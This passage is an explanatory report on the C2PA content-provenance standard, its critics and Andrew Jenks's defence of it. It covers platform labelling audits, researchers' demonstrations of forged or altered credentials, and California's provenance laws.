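# Criticisms of C2PA content provenance and Andrew Jenks's responses

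## How C2PA works and what part Andrew Jenks has played

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry body that publishes a technical standard, also known as C2PA, for attaching signed records of origin and editing to images, video, audio and documents. These records are publicly called Content Credentials. Provenance here means a file's history: which device or program made it, how it was edited, and whether generative AI was involved. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021. In *C2PA Content Credentials Explained*, C2PA (2025) said it comprised over 300 organisations, institutions and individuals.

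Andrew Jenks, Microsoft's director of media provenance, chaired the coalition for several years and argued its case in public. Critics of the standard say that people can easily strip or forge the records, that the labels create false confidence, that the system exposes photographers and other creators, and that it lets a few large firms decide whose media counts as trustworthy. The strength of those objections depends on what the technology does, especially what a successful check proves.

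### From camera to reader

When a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard, the camera stores the image and writes a set of assertions. Each assertion is a single statement about the file, such as the camera model or the time of capture. The specification lists 20 standard assertions and requires two of them. The first, the actions assertion, records what happened to the file, in this case that the camera created it. The second, the hard binding, ties the record to this exact image with a hash, a short number that software computes from the data. Anyone can recompute the hash later, and a change to a single pixel gives a different number.

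The camera then gathers the assertions into a structure called the claim and signs it with a private key that stays in the camera. The photograph carries the matching public key in a signing certificate, a digital document that ties the key to a particular device, program or organisation. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key will verify. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which is usually embedded in the image file. C2PA uses existing cryptography, and its certificates follow the X.509 format that web browsers already use to identify websites.

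Certificates expire, and an issuer can revoke one early if somebody steals or misuses the key. A signer can therefore ask an online service for a trusted time-stamp, which establishes that the manifest existed while the certificate was valid. A camera in a flooded town may well have no connection, so the standard allows someone to add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate has not expired. Without a time-stamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

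At the newspaper, a picture editor crops the photograph and lightens it. This changes the data, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing program leaves the camera's manifest as it is and writes a second one, with its own list of actions, a hash of the edited image and its own signature. The program also records the original photograph as an ingredient, the standard's word for earlier material used in the current file. A clip inside a longer video can be an ingredient, and so can the prompt typed into an AI image generator. When the program records the photograph as an ingredient, it checks the first manifest and stores the result in the second.

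A validator is software that checks a manifest and shows the reader the result. It tests whether the signature on the claim is correct under the public key in the certificate, and whether hashing the image as the reader received it gives the hash in the newest manifest. Because the claim contains a hash of every assertion, changing an assertion makes the check fail, just as changing a pixel does. The validator also checks who issued the certificate and whether that issuer is on the trust list. If someone paints a person out of the flooded street with a program that does not support C2PA and leaves the old manifest in place, the hashes will differ and the check will fail. If the file has no manifest, the validator has nothing to check, and the absence is no evidence that the picture is fake.

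The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, reported on a demonstration of such a chain in Toronto in April 2026. Staff from the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada and the European Broadcasting Union took material from a Sony camera through Adobe Premiere and a publishing tool to an open-source video player. The European Broadcasting Union had built the publishing tool, so the demonstration is good evidence that the parts work together but weaker evidence that an ordinary newsroom could assemble them.

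### What a valid result proves

A valid result shows that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has altered the protected data since, but not that the scene was real or the assertions are accurate. If the photographer had staged the flood with a fire hose, the camera would have signed the picture in the same way.

C2PA says that Content Credentials "do not provide value judgments" on whether provenance data is true. A check covers whether the data is well-formed, free from tampering and signed by someone with a certificate from a recognised issuer. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report that Jenks co-authored, likewise states that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true" and that trust in the content depends on how far the consumer trusts the signer.

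Version 2.0 of the standard, from January 2024, removed the identity of people and organisations from the core record. The signature now "attests only to the tool that produced it", according to Kaptur, a website that covers the imaging business. A check on the flood picture would therefore identify the camera and the editing program, but not the photographer or the newspaper. To name them, a publisher can add an identity assertion, an optional second signature defined by a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). At the Toronto meeting, Tim Murphy of the company Pixelstream compared the core credential to the nutrition label on a can of soup and the identity assertion to the brand on the front.

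### Trust list, certification and back-up methods

Anyone can generate a pair of keys and a certificate, so a mathematically correct signature means little by itself. The trust list names the certificate issuers whose signatures validators should accept. C2PA keeps its own list instead of using the browsers' list. It scheduled an earlier, interim list to freeze on 1 January 2026.

Getting onto the official list requires going through the Conformance Program, which C2PA launched in 2025. The program tests products that create or read credentials, and certificate issuers, against the specification and a set of security requirements. Each certificate records the security level the product reached. There were two levels at launch, and *Raising the bar for trust*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-run association that promotes the standard, named Google's Pixel 10 phone as the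 first device to meet the higher one. People disagree about whether certification makes a product secure and about who can get it.

Social media platforms routinely resize pictures, which often removes or corrupts the manifest. An imperceptible watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels or sound itself, can survive such processing. It carries an identifier that a validator can use to fetch a stored copy of the manifest.

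A fingerprint serves the same purpose without changing the file. It is a short code that software computes from the content and looks up in a database. Unlike the hashes used in hard bindings, fingerprints are similar for similar files. Because the match is approximate, C2PA recommends that a person review the search results.

The coalition calls a credential with one of these back-ups "durable". Young and colleagues use a stricter term, high-confidence validation, for a result that cryptographically matches a file to its signed record. A validator can reach such a result from the manifest in the file or from a watermark that leads back to a valid manifest, but not from a fingerprint match.

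### Jenks's career in the coalition

Microsoft's staff profile *Andrew Jenks* describes him as head of the Azure Media Security team and director of PlayReady, a system that more than a thousand streaming services use to stop unauthorised copying. He also represented Microsoft in the industry bodies for Blu-ray discs and their copy protection. In a history of its provenance work, Microsoft names him among the engineers who developed Authentication of Media via Provenance (AMP), the forerunner of C2PA. In *Fighting the fakes*, a 2025 interview with Jenks for the magazine *Technology Record*, Smith explains that under AMP a publisher uploaded a manifest for each item to a central database, where a browser could look it up. Microsoft and its partners kept the signed manifest in C2PA.

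Jenks was chair of C2PA by March 2022, when he welcomed Sony to its steering committee in an announcement by the coalition (Sony, 2022). He still held the post in December 2024, according to the page for an Avid podcast on which he was the guest (*Making the Media S5E07*, 2024). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, listed him as chair on a speaker page for a joint event with C2PA planned for 5 November 2025 (ITIF, *Andrew Jenks*).

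Jenks is no longer the chair, although his Microsoft profile still gives him the title. ITIF's *Context Matters* (2025) lists Clement Wolf of Google, but not Jenks, among the speakers at the 5 March 2026 event. IPTC's agenda for the Toronto meeting of 16 April 2026 called Dan Dzuban of Sony the acting chair, and on 27 July C2PA (2026) quoted Wolf as chair. C2PA's list of announcements from 2021 to July 2026 doesn't include a change of chair. If the think tank's billing was up to date, Jenks left the post between autumn 2025 and mid-April 2026.

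### His case for the standard

Jenks set out his argument in March 2023 at a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) event in Washington. In the CSIS transcript, *We Hold These Truths*, he first distinguishes trust from transparency, which he thinks people constantly confuse. He said that "trust flows from the user backwards" and that newspapers do not choose who trusts them. Readers, he argued, deserve a way to know that an item really came from a source they have already decided to trust. On this view, a valid credential does not need to establish whether a picture is true, because readers have always made that judgement themselves.

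The argument is good, but the later change to the standard has made it harder to apply. In 2023 Jenks gave "this piece of media was published by a news network" as an example of a fact that provenance would bind to a file. Since version 2.0, that fact has needed the optional identity assertion. Without it, a reader who trusts the BBC gains little from learning that a picture came from a Sony camera.

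He also described provenance as a way to bind facts to media "in a way that's unforgeable". Both he and Andy Parsons of Adobe told the audience that "math doesn't lie", each crediting the other with the phrase. The coalition's technical documents make a weaker claim, that a manifest is tamper-evident, meaning that a check will expose an alteration. "Unforgeable" fairly describes a signature whose key nobody has stolen, but not the whole record, since keys can leak and a signer can sign a false statement. Jenks also told the audience that no single technique would be enough against deepfakes and that the problem needed "an ecosystem wide solution".

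His working example that day was a phone application built on the standard and on Microsoft's cloud, which he presented with Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic. A Ukrainian organisation, the Anti-Corruption Headquarters, was using it to photograph war damage to cultural sites, so that the photographers could answer anyone who later dismissed the pictures as altered. This kind of use probably suits the standard best, because the photographers want the record to survive and the journalists and investigators who receive the pictures have a reason to examine it.

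The comparison with a Swiss Army knife comes from *Transparency and Trust* (December 2024), an interview with Jenks published by Avid, which makes editing software and is itself a C2PA member. Jenks called the standard "an underlying technology that enables a bunch of scenarios". He said technical people understand it as a security improvement, marketers as brand protection, and journalists as a way to keep attribution attached to their material. He was open about the coalition telling each audience a different story. The comparison accurately describes the range of uses, but not how well the standard serves each one. For example, a company that signs its advertisements can prove which ones are genuine, but the signature doesn't directly help it spot a fake that carries no credentials.

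In the same interview he called the question of whether AI had created an image "passe". He thought the useful question was which parts AI had altered, how, and at what point in the work, and he conceded that the industry lacked the vocabulary to describe this. A chain of manifests can hold this information if each program in the chain records its edits in enough detail.

By spring 2025 Jenks was putting more emphasis on what Content Credentials need alongside them. He told Smith that they are "even stronger when combined with other technologies", naming watermarks and fingerprints, and that public education was "imperative". Both interviews appeared in a sympathetic outlet, *Technology Record*, which is published with Microsoft's "support and guidance". Jenks does not answer a named critic in either published interview.

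His other statements as chair are short quotations in coalition press releases, and they are less careful than his argument in Washington. In 2022 he spoke of a standard "to combat mis/disinformation online". When the advertising group Publicis joined in June 2023, C2PA quoted him on a "core mission of establishing trust across all online media", which fits poorly with the idea that trust starts with the user. The 2024 releases put more emphasis on transparency. When Google joined that February, C2PA quoted him on an approach that "empowers people to make decisions". In September he said that adoption was reaching "a tipping point", in a release that Digital Media Net reposted.

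Microsoft's January 2026 report is the most detailed document with Jenks's name on it, but also the hardest to use as evidence of his own views, because it has twelve authors and doesn't mark any passage as his. It is far more guarded than the 2023 speech, with long passages on how attackers can defeat provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints.

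## Removed credentials and misread labels

Removing a Content Credential takes no skill. A screenshot of the flooded street is a new file that contains the picture without its manifest. Re-saving the photograph in a program that doesn't support the standard, or uploading it to most social platforms, can also remove the manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent".

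Critics argue that as long as most files have never had a manifest, a reader who finds none can't tell a fake whose manifest was removed from a news photograph that lost its own, or from a holiday snap that never had one. Removing the record therefore doesn't expose a forger. The scheme is also voluntary. The Washington Post, in a report collected by the AI Incident Database, called it "effectively useless" if social media platforms don't implement it. That is a fair criticism for pictures people see in a feed, but too harsh for uses like the Ukrainian one, where photographers can give investigators the original file.

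### What platforms keep and show

Since October 2025, three audits have posted AI-made files to social platforms and counted how many the platforms labelled. The news outlet Indicator ran the first, publishing 516 posts over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. Andy Parsons of Adobe conceded to Indicator that "display on platforms is inconsistent" and that some platforms read the data for internal purposes without showing it to users. He expected display to increase.

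Results varied by platform when Indicator repeated its test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The generators were partly at fault. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to attach Content Credentials to its own output. It used an older, unsigned metadata tag instead, and IPTC concluded that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube were not reading that tag.

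Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, also checked what remained of each file afterwards. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten AI tools for a photorealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools make only images or only videos, so this produced 17 files, 15 of which carried a machine-readable sign of AI origin. The researchers posted the files from empty accounts and waited 24 hours. Instagram labelled 14 of the 17 files, TikTok 10 and X 7. YouTube, where they posted only videos, labelled 5 of 8, bringing the total to 36 of 59 posts, or 61%. TikTok lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, which had verifiable Content Credentials.

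When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone. The signals that remained were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read, including SynthID, Google's imperceptible watermark. TikTok consistently added its own signals, including Content Credentials, to files it had labelled.

With one prompt for every tool, the ranking of platforms means little, and Instagram's move from worst to best may partly reflect the different test files. The loss of metadata is firmer evidence because it recurred across platforms. But all three audits measured labels on AI content. Their figures don't show whether a platform would tell readers where a signed camera photograph came from, which is closer to the use Jenks stressed in Washington.

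### Labels read as verdicts

Visible labels can also mislead. Senator Becker, who wrote California's law on marking AI content, argued that they imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, "regardless of whether either inference is warranted". His statement appears in *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of his bill to amend the law.

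The user studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review give him some support. Labels can help people recognise AI content, but some of the studies found that they also make people less likely to believe true claims made with it and more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. The second effect matters because so much AI content is unlabelled. In a sample of posts on subjects such as war, floods and elections, the same team found a platform-applied label on only 33% of the items its annotators judged to be deepfakes. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

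Creators face the opposite error when platforms label human work as AI-generated. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), 13 platforms said they label AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo offered a way to appeal a wrong label.

### Layers on top of the manifest

In 2025, Jenks proposed addressing the removal of credentials with watermarks, fingerprints and public education. In 2024, he had responded to the problem of crude labels by asking which parts AI had altered. Layering watermarks and fingerprints with credentials also has support outside the coalition. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with partner agencies, describes it as a way to retrieve lost records. Jenks doesn't explain in either interview what a validator should conclude when the layers disagree, but the 2026 Microsoft report discusses this at length.

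Young and colleagues assume favourable conditions, in which a cloud service generates and signs the file, adds a watermark and computes a fingerprint, and databases link all three to a stored copy of the manifest. The validator can find the attached manifest present with a matching hash, present with a different hash, or absent. The watermark and fingerprint checks each have five possible outcomes, including cases where the validator can't reach the database, so there are 75 combinations in total. The report lists 60 that attacks and errors could produce, and sorts them into five result states.

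| Result state | What the validator has found | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media validates | A valid manifest attached to an exact copy of the signed file | 16 | High |
| Match | A watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash | 4 | High |
| Possible match | A fingerprint that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash; a person must review it | 8 | Low or lowest |
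| Media modified | A manifest whose hash differs from that of the file | 10 | Low or lowest |
| Indeterminate | Missing or conflicting evidence | 22 | Low, lowest or none |

These combinations are logical possibilities, so the 20 high-confidence ones don't imply that a third of real files would pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to end with no usable result until more of the industry adopts C2PA.

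The 20 combinations reduce to two routes. Suppose Microsoft's cloud generates, watermarks and signs an AI picture of a flooded street. On the first route, the picture reaches the reader intact and its attached manifest passes every check. The validator then stops, because the watermark and fingerprint would add nothing to the result.

The second route applies when someone has removed the manifest but left the image data unchanged. The validator uses the watermark to find the copy of the manifest in Microsoft's store, and the hash recorded there matches the hash of the image it received. The same route works if an attacker has attached a different manifest that doesn't match the image, because the watermark still leads to the original manifest.

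If a platform compresses the picture during upload, the watermark survives and the validator fetches the right manifest, but the hashes differ. They would also differ if someone had painted a stranded family onto a roof, or had copied the watermark from another picture, which Young and colleagues consider difficult but possible. The fingerprint can't reliably tell these cases apart, because a small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint. The report gives such a file low confidence.

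This considerably limits the layering reply. The resizing and re-encoding that destroy manifests also change the hash, as does taking a screenshot. For much of what people see in a feed, a watermark can therefore recover the record but can't restore certainty that it matches the picture. Watermark recovery fully works only for files that lost their manifest while the media data stayed unchanged.

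Young and colleagues recommend that providers of validation tools consider showing the public only high-confidence results, because people may trust weaker ones too much. Investigators would still have access to the rest. Tools that do show the public weaker results should clearly separate them from the strong ones. The team acknowledges a trade-off between how much content is shown and how reliable it is. Its advice reduces misreading but leaves more content unlabeled, which was the critics' first complaint. Leaving content unlabeled is probably the better error, since a false "AI" label on a picture of an atrocity does more damage than no label.

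The report states that "no foolproof method for media integrity and authentication exists", and its authors expect state-backed attackers to defeat even the best versions of all three techniques. People who make malicious content with open-source models can avoid the whole scheme because their files never receive a manifest or watermark. The report also describes widespread confusion about what these methods do, but leaves detailed user studies to later work. The need for education, Jenks's second remedy, is therefore plausible, but the report doesn't test what would meet it.

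### An accurate label on a real photograph

One attack in the report requires no false statement. The attacker opens a genuine photograph, such as a news photo of a flooded street, in an AI editing tool and uses the "fill" or "erase" function to change something trivial, like a patch of sky. The tool signs the result and correctly records that AI modified part of it. The attacker can then circulate this version as evidence that the flood never happened. A validator that reads only the watermark will report that the image is AI-generated or modified, and the reader can't see how little has changed.

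The California committee's analysis describes a cruder version, in which someone runs a real picture through an AI generator and gets the same picture back, with only a watermark added that labels it as AI-generated.

Young and colleagues propose defeating the attack by having the validator show a thumbnail of the original and mark the region that AI edited. A reader could then see that AI had changed a rectangle of sky but not the street, and judge whether the edit mattered. This puts Jenks's 2024 argument into practice, and it addresses misread labels much better than a warning that labels have limits.

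It depends on the editing tool recording the region and keeping the original as an ingredient, and on the platform preserving that detail and offering it to users. Current displays are far from this. For the report, a Microsoft Designer picture with Content Credentials was posted on several platforms. LinkedIn showed the credential automatically, but in the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the uploader had chosen to declare AI use.

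The attacker can also counter this simply by taking a screenshot of the edited photograph, which discards the record of where the edit lies but may leave a robust watermark intact. Validators that follow the report's advice would then show nothing because the hash no longer matches, but anyone using only a watermark detector would still see a real photograph marked as AI.

### When manifest and watermark disagree

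Layering relies on the second signal supporting the first. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) built files in which the two conflict. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, a publicly available model, and used Meta's Pixel Seal to embed a 256-bit watermark in each. They then signed the images with a manifest that recorded an edit in a photo editor and left out the field for AI origin.

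The manifest passed its check because nobody had altered the image after signing. The watermark also passed its check, and it marked the same image as AI-generated. The attack didn't require stealing a key or breaking any cryptography. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the C2PA specification doesn't require a signer to declare that AI made the image.

They propose reading both signals together and flagging any contradiction. They tested this on 3,500 images: 500 for each of four combinations of manifest and watermark, and another 1,500 contradictory images that had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The joint check classified every image correctly, but the team made the task easier by using a watermark it knew to look for and no camera photographs. The team also signed with its own certificate, which a validator using C2PA's trust list would not accept. The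 experiment establishes the gap in the logic, but it did not test how readily a certified program would sign a file with contradictory signals.

Microsoft's procedure would miss the contradiction. Its first route ends once the attached manifest verifies, so if a trusted program had signed one of these images, the validator would return "media validates" with high confidence and never check the watermark. The table of 60 combinations doesn't include this case. In every row with a valid attached manifest, the watermark either agrees with it, can't be read, or points to a manifest missing from the store. Young and colleagues call the table illustrative, and the result would be correct by their definition, because high confidence means only that the signer's record is unchanged. But a reader shown an editing history that doesn't mention AI would still be misled.

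A joint check looks like a sensible addition, but it needs access to watermark detectors. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can query a public detector repeatedly until they learn how to beat it, and they want extra safeguards before companies make one public. Platforms could run the check sooner than ordinary readers could.

### California's rule and Microsoft's own practice

If platforms won't preserve credentials voluntarily, legislators can require them to. California did so in October 2025 with AB 853, which carries civil penalties of $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. The state has since revised the duties. The governor signed the current text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

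From that date a large platform must detect provenance data, indicate whether it identifies the content as AI-made or camera-captured, and let users inspect it. It also must not, "to the extent technically feasible, knowingly strip" such data or a digital signature. This is narrower than a duty to keep every credential working. A platform could resize a picture and leave the manifest in place, but the manifest would then fail validation because the hash had changed. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore adding a new manifest after such processing, but California's law doesn't require one. A platform also doesn't have to keep personal information to meet its duties to display and offer data, so a photographer's name may be lost.

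A companion law, SB 1000, increases the number of marked files. It took effect when it was signed, also on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that it covers publicly accessible AI generators of any size, whereas the earlier law covered only those with more than a million monthly users. Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) adds that the revised law focuses on disclosures embedded in the file instead of visible ones, which fits Becker's worry about how people read labels.

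The European Union has required providers to put machine-readable marks on AI output since August 2026, with four extra months for existing systems. But as Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, the Digital Services Act does not require very large platforms to mark deepfakes prominently. It only lists this among the measures they may take against systemic risks.

Microsoft could act on its own report without waiting for legislation. Young and colleagues address their advice to validation tool providers, platforms and "companies", mostly as things they "should consider" or "should explore", and Microsoft does not commit in the report to following it. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, tied for first place in Indicator's March audit but still left a third of the AI content unlabelled. Some of the unlabelled items were Meta pictures that carried only the unsigned tag. Indicator counted these as failures,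 but the Microsoft report warns against showing people metadata that anyone can edit.

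## Forged credentials and weaknesses in the specification

Since September 2025, researchers and one photographer have shown that an outsider can get a valid signature on a false record and can alter a signed file in places the check doesn't cover. Either problem defeats the argument that a signed record should be safer than Meta's unsigned tag. None of these attacks broke the underlying cryptography, so the claim that "math doesn't lie" still holds. The problems are in what the signatures cover and who can get one.

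### The UMBC analysis

The most thorough criticism comes from a team at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), the company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examines version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the Conformance Program. The team's summary of 23 April extends the findings to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

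As part of the work, the team described C2PA's core protocols in a mathematical model and analysed it with CPSA, a program that works out every essentially different way a protocol can run when an attacker controls the messages. Unlike ordinary testing, which finds mistakes in one product, this kind of formal analysis can find mistakes in the specification that end up in a product even if its programmers follow the specification perfectly.

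The researchers read C2PA as making only two security claims. The first, claim integrity, is that a conforming validator can detect tampering with the credentials. The second, weak file integrity, is that it can detect changes to the file except in parts the signer left out of the hash. The researchers add three goals that they think any such system needs. The signing device and the validator should agree on the time-stamp, conforming validators with the same version and trust list should give the same result, and a validator should detect a change to any bit of the file.

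They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five goals. C2PA never adopted the three added goals, so missing them isn't a broken promise. The charge that it fails its own two goals rests largely on revocation. If a validator accepts a key known to be compromised, whoever holds the key can rewrite the record and sign it again.

Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor is a long-standing critic who, according to UMBC (2026), has been evaluating C2PA since its introduction in 2021. The university's project wasn't neutral at the start either, since the page for UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group* already described the specification as vulnerable when it set out the plan for a formal analysis. But the main demonstrations are image files that other people can run through the same validators, so they don't depend on trusting the team. The NSA author's involvement is surprising,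 because the NSA and its partner agencies had published guidance favourable to Content Credentials in January 2025.

### Replacing a time-stamp

When the camera in the flooded street signs its photograph, it sends a short code computed from the signature to a time-stamping service. The service adds the current time, signs the code and time together, and sends back the result, which the camera stores beside its own signature. The camera's signature can't cover the time-stamp, which didn't exist when the camera signed, and nothing in the signed data refers to it.

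Someone can therefore replace the time-stamp, and every signature in the file will still be valid. An honest time-stamping service stamps only the current time, so the new date can be later than the true one but not earlier. Someone could still pass off a photo of an old flood as one taken today. When Golaszewski and colleagues altered the time-stamp on a test image, the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the changed date without warning that it might not be the original.

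The Microsoft report discusses this kind of deception only for ordinary, unsigned metadata. Young and colleagues expect a validator to defeat it by showing only the secure record, but that doesn't help if the misleading date is in the secure record. The UMBC team would instead put time-stamped evidence in an assertion, within the material that the camera signs, so that replacing the evidence would invalidate the signature.

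Some signed files have already stopped validating, partly because their certificates expired. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot with C2PA validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Google has dealt with part of this problem on its newest phones. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel 10 keeps a protected clock, separate from the one the user can set, and time-stamps its own photographs even when offline.

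### The Nikon case and revoked certificates

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a serious flaw. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could combine several images, including one from a camera without the feature, and sign the result as its own. Horshack then made the camera put a genuine signature on an AI-generated image.

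Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and apologised. Later that month it promised a fix and said it would revoke every certificate issued so far, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The UMBC team dates the revocation of the camera's certificate to November. Revoking them all was probably the only safe course, but it presumably also left honest photographs that Nikon's customers had signed without a valid certificate.

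After Nikon revoked the certificate, it could do little more by itself. Golaszewski and colleagues then ran a Horshack image through two certified validators. Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while a tool called Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither told the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate. A company blog, SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*, gives a plausible cause: common validation tools don't check for revocation unless the user turns the check on, and with it on, the Nikon forgeries fail.

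To protect privacy, the specification lets validators skip the revocation check. The only method it permits is the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which the validator contacts the issuer to find out whether a certificate has been revoked. The issuer therefore learns when somebody examines a file signed with that certificate. A Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every photograph, so the request could identify a single photograph.

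The critics' alternative is the certificate revocation list, an older method that C2PA forbids. The issuer publishes a list of every certificate it has revoked, and the validator downloads the list and searches it locally, so the issuer never learns which certificate is being checked. This looks like the better design because it reduces the privacy risk that led C2PA to make this important check optional.

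The gap also weakens a defence in the Microsoft report. Young and colleagues consider an attacker who signs an AI picture with a stolen certificate and adds a statement that a camera took it. They expect a good validator to catch this "if the certificate's theft was known and reported". In Nikon's case, certified validators returned opposite results even though everyone concerned knew about the flaw.

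### Location data outside the hash

A signer can mark an exclusion range, a stretch of bytes that the manifest's hash skips. The purpose is again privacy. A photographer may want to delete the location before publishing a picture, and if the hash covered the location, deleting it would break the signature.

But anyone who can delete those bytes without detection can also overwrite them. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the location in an exclusion range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the coordinates in a photograph from that phone, and ProofMode Verify, another certified validator, displayed the false location without detecting the change. Someone could alter a genuine picture of a flood in one city this way to support a story about another.

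C2PA can fairly say that its rules worked as written, since it never promised to protect excluded bytes, but a reader who sees a location next to a successful check can't be expected to know that. The UMBC team wants the signature to protect the whole file and proposes additional signatures to handle deletions. A smaller fix would be for validators to hide excluded data or clearly mark it as unprotected, in line with the Microsoft report's advice to separate secure from insecure information.

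### What certification tests

The Conformance Program is the coalition's main answer to doubts about particular products. Young and colleagues describe it as an industry-wide assurance process that helps make provenance signals "technically robust". Golaszewski and colleagues found that it certified products without examining their source code or how they functioned, relying largely on what companies reported about themselves. They also found that it set no security requirements for validators. These gaps would explain how two certified tools could disagree about the same Nikon file.

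The criticism is less fair to products that create credentials, because C2PA does publish security requirements for them. At Assurance Level 2, the higher of the two levels, an issuer needs evidence that is hard to fake. When a Pixel 10 requests a signing certificate, Google's servers check that the phone is genuine, that it started up with an approved version of Android, that the request comes from the real camera app, and how recently the phone received security updates. The servers run these technical tests on phones in use. However, Google makes the phone and the app and also issues the certificate.

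### Forged Pixel photographs

On 25 August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image whose credentials describe it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. He chose that app because it held Level 2, which in theory made it the strongest target. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) also links to a YouTube video that YouTube labelled as "captured with a camera", although Buchanan had not filmed it with one.

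A Pixel phone keeps its signing key in a separate security chip. Buchanan never extracted the key and didn't need to, because anyone with full control of the phone's operating system can have the chip sign any data, and the chip cannot verify that the data came from the lens. Google's checks are supposed to keep such phones from getting certificates. They detect a phone that its owner has unlocked in the official way, because the phone reports the unlocking, but they miss one that was started normally and then taken over through a security flaw, because everything it reports is still true.

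Lynch and Hanna acknowledged in 2025 that the system depends on an intact app and operating system with current security updates. Buchanan replied that updates aren't enough. When he wrote, a publicly available exploit worked on fully updated Pixel phones, and he had first used a hardware attack that software updates mostly can't fix. He said the relevant companies had known of the problems for at least 90 days.

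The comparison is slightly inexact because Google announced the rating for the app on the Pixel 10, while Buchanan says he personally tested the software exploit on the older 8a and 9a. That difference offers little reassurance, since the weakness is in how Android attests that a phone is trustworthy, and the exploit covered most Pixel models.

Few people who post fakes will go to this trouble. Buchanan worries about governments and phone-forensics companies, which can afford to stockpile unpublished exploits and whose forgeries could do the most harm. One compromised phone can also sign any number of pictures for other people. Finding them all afterwards may be difficult because Google, to protect honest users, designed the certificates so that nobody, including Google, could link two photographs from the same phone. Revoking the certificate on one forgery would therefore not expose the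 rest.

### Replies from Jenks and the companies

The sources consulted contain no reply from Jenks to the UMBC analysis, the Nikon case or Buchanan's forgery, and none from C2PA to the UMBC team. They also contain no statement from Google about Buchanan's work, although the label on his YouTube video disappeared the day he published, apparently because Google removed it. He replaced the link with another forgery.

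Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, though they don't specify which in their summary. They say that version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their concerns.

The closest thing to a reply from Jenks is the January 2026 Microsoft report that bears his name, though it appeared before the UMBC analysis and Buchanan's post. In it, Young and colleagues concede that a conventional offline device, such as an ordinary camera, can't produce high-confidence results. In a data centre, trustworthy administrators control both the signing key and the program that writes the manifest. On a personal computer, the owner can replace any program, including the one that writes the manifest. The usual protections are also much better at preventing someone from copying a key than at preventing an unauthorised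 program from using it.

Their remedy is a secure enclave, a protected area of the device's hardware that is separate from the main operating system. The enclave must hold both the signing key and the program that assembles and signs the manifest. The data going into the enclave also needs protection, or the device will sign whatever an attacker supplies, which is roughly how the Nikon camera failed.

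The report was too optimistic about phones. It calls the problem "relatively tractable" because Android and iOS can detect whether someone has taken control of the operating system, and it cites Google's account of the Pixel. Seven months later, Buchanan showed that an Android phone can fail to detect such a takeover.

The report also recommends certificates that reflect how secure the signing device is, which version 2.3 makes possible. A validator could then treat a cheap camera's signature with more caution than a cloud service's. This is a sensible improvement, but when the report came out there was not yet any guidance on how to show readers the difference. It also wouldn't have exposed the Pixel forgery, because a security level describes the protection built into a type of product and can't show that someone has since broken into a particular phone.

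The report's advice is not entirely consistent. It says that offline devices can't deliver high confidence, but its sorting of 60 combinations gives the top rating to any valid manifest attached to an unchanged file, and it recommends that validators show such results from offline devices. The pressure to show them is understandable, since the report also says that people without a connection need secure ways to sign on the spot.

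### Signing inside the sensor

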